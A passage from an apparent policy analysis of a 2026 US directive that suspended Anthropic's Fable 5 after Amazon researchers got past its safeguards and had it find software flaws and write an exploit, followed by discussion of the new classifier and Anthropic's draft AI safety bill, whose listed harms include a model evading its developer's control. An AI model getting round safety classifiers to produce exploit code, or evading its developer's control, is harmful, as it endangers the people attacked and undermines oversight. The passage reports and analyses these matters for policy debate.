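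The evidence was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government gave the company only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

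Officials disagreed. One told Axios that only Anthropic's model had reached the level of a national security threat, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had not taken the warning seriously. A minor bypass can suggest that a worse one is possible, and UK AISI's early progress gave officials some reason to worry. This justified urgent further tests, but it did not show that the bypass had given anyone the model's most dangerous abilities.

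The controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless requests. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models.

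In a post on X, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A Commerce official later told Congress that the original decision had neither gone through an interagency review nor needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The directive was probably a false alarm about what the bypass made possible, but it led to a stronger filter. It also showed that a government can stop a model within hours without publishing evidence that others can check.

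### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that, under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

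The bill would therefore let someone other than the developer make a finding. But developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, so an evaluator would have a reason to please a developer that might hire it again. Anthropic recognises this problem and advises in its policy against using reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI companies.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The harm would have to exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic's public proposal in June had also covered AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz,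 2026). Because the draft omits this, Anthropic's November finding that it had met its automated-research threshold would not have been enough for the government to act under the bill.

The standard of proof would exclude much of the evidence that developers now act on. Suppose a missed danger does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, and a court requires the government to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. At a 30 percent probability of catastrophe, the expected harm is 0.7 units from blocking the model and 2.7 from allowing it. The government would lose the case because the probability is below 50 percent, even though blocking the model is clearly better.

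The word "imminent" makes the standard even harder to meet, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not whether anyone is about to use it. If there is an 80 percent chance that a model can carry out a catastrophic attack, and a 20 percent chance that someone would soon use such a model that way, the probability of an imminent attack is only 16 percent. A court could read the bill more broadly, as requiring only that a serious risk exist now. On that reading, OpenAI's working attacks in September might have been enough to block Astra, but its August statement that it could not rule out a critical ability probably would not have been.

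Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

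The June directive shows why a developer would want a court involved. A judge could have made the Commerce Department produce its evidence and given Anthropic a chance to answer it. But a law can require a hearing without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. It could allow a two-week hold on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension, since a short hold does far less harm than a permanent block if the model turns out to be safe.
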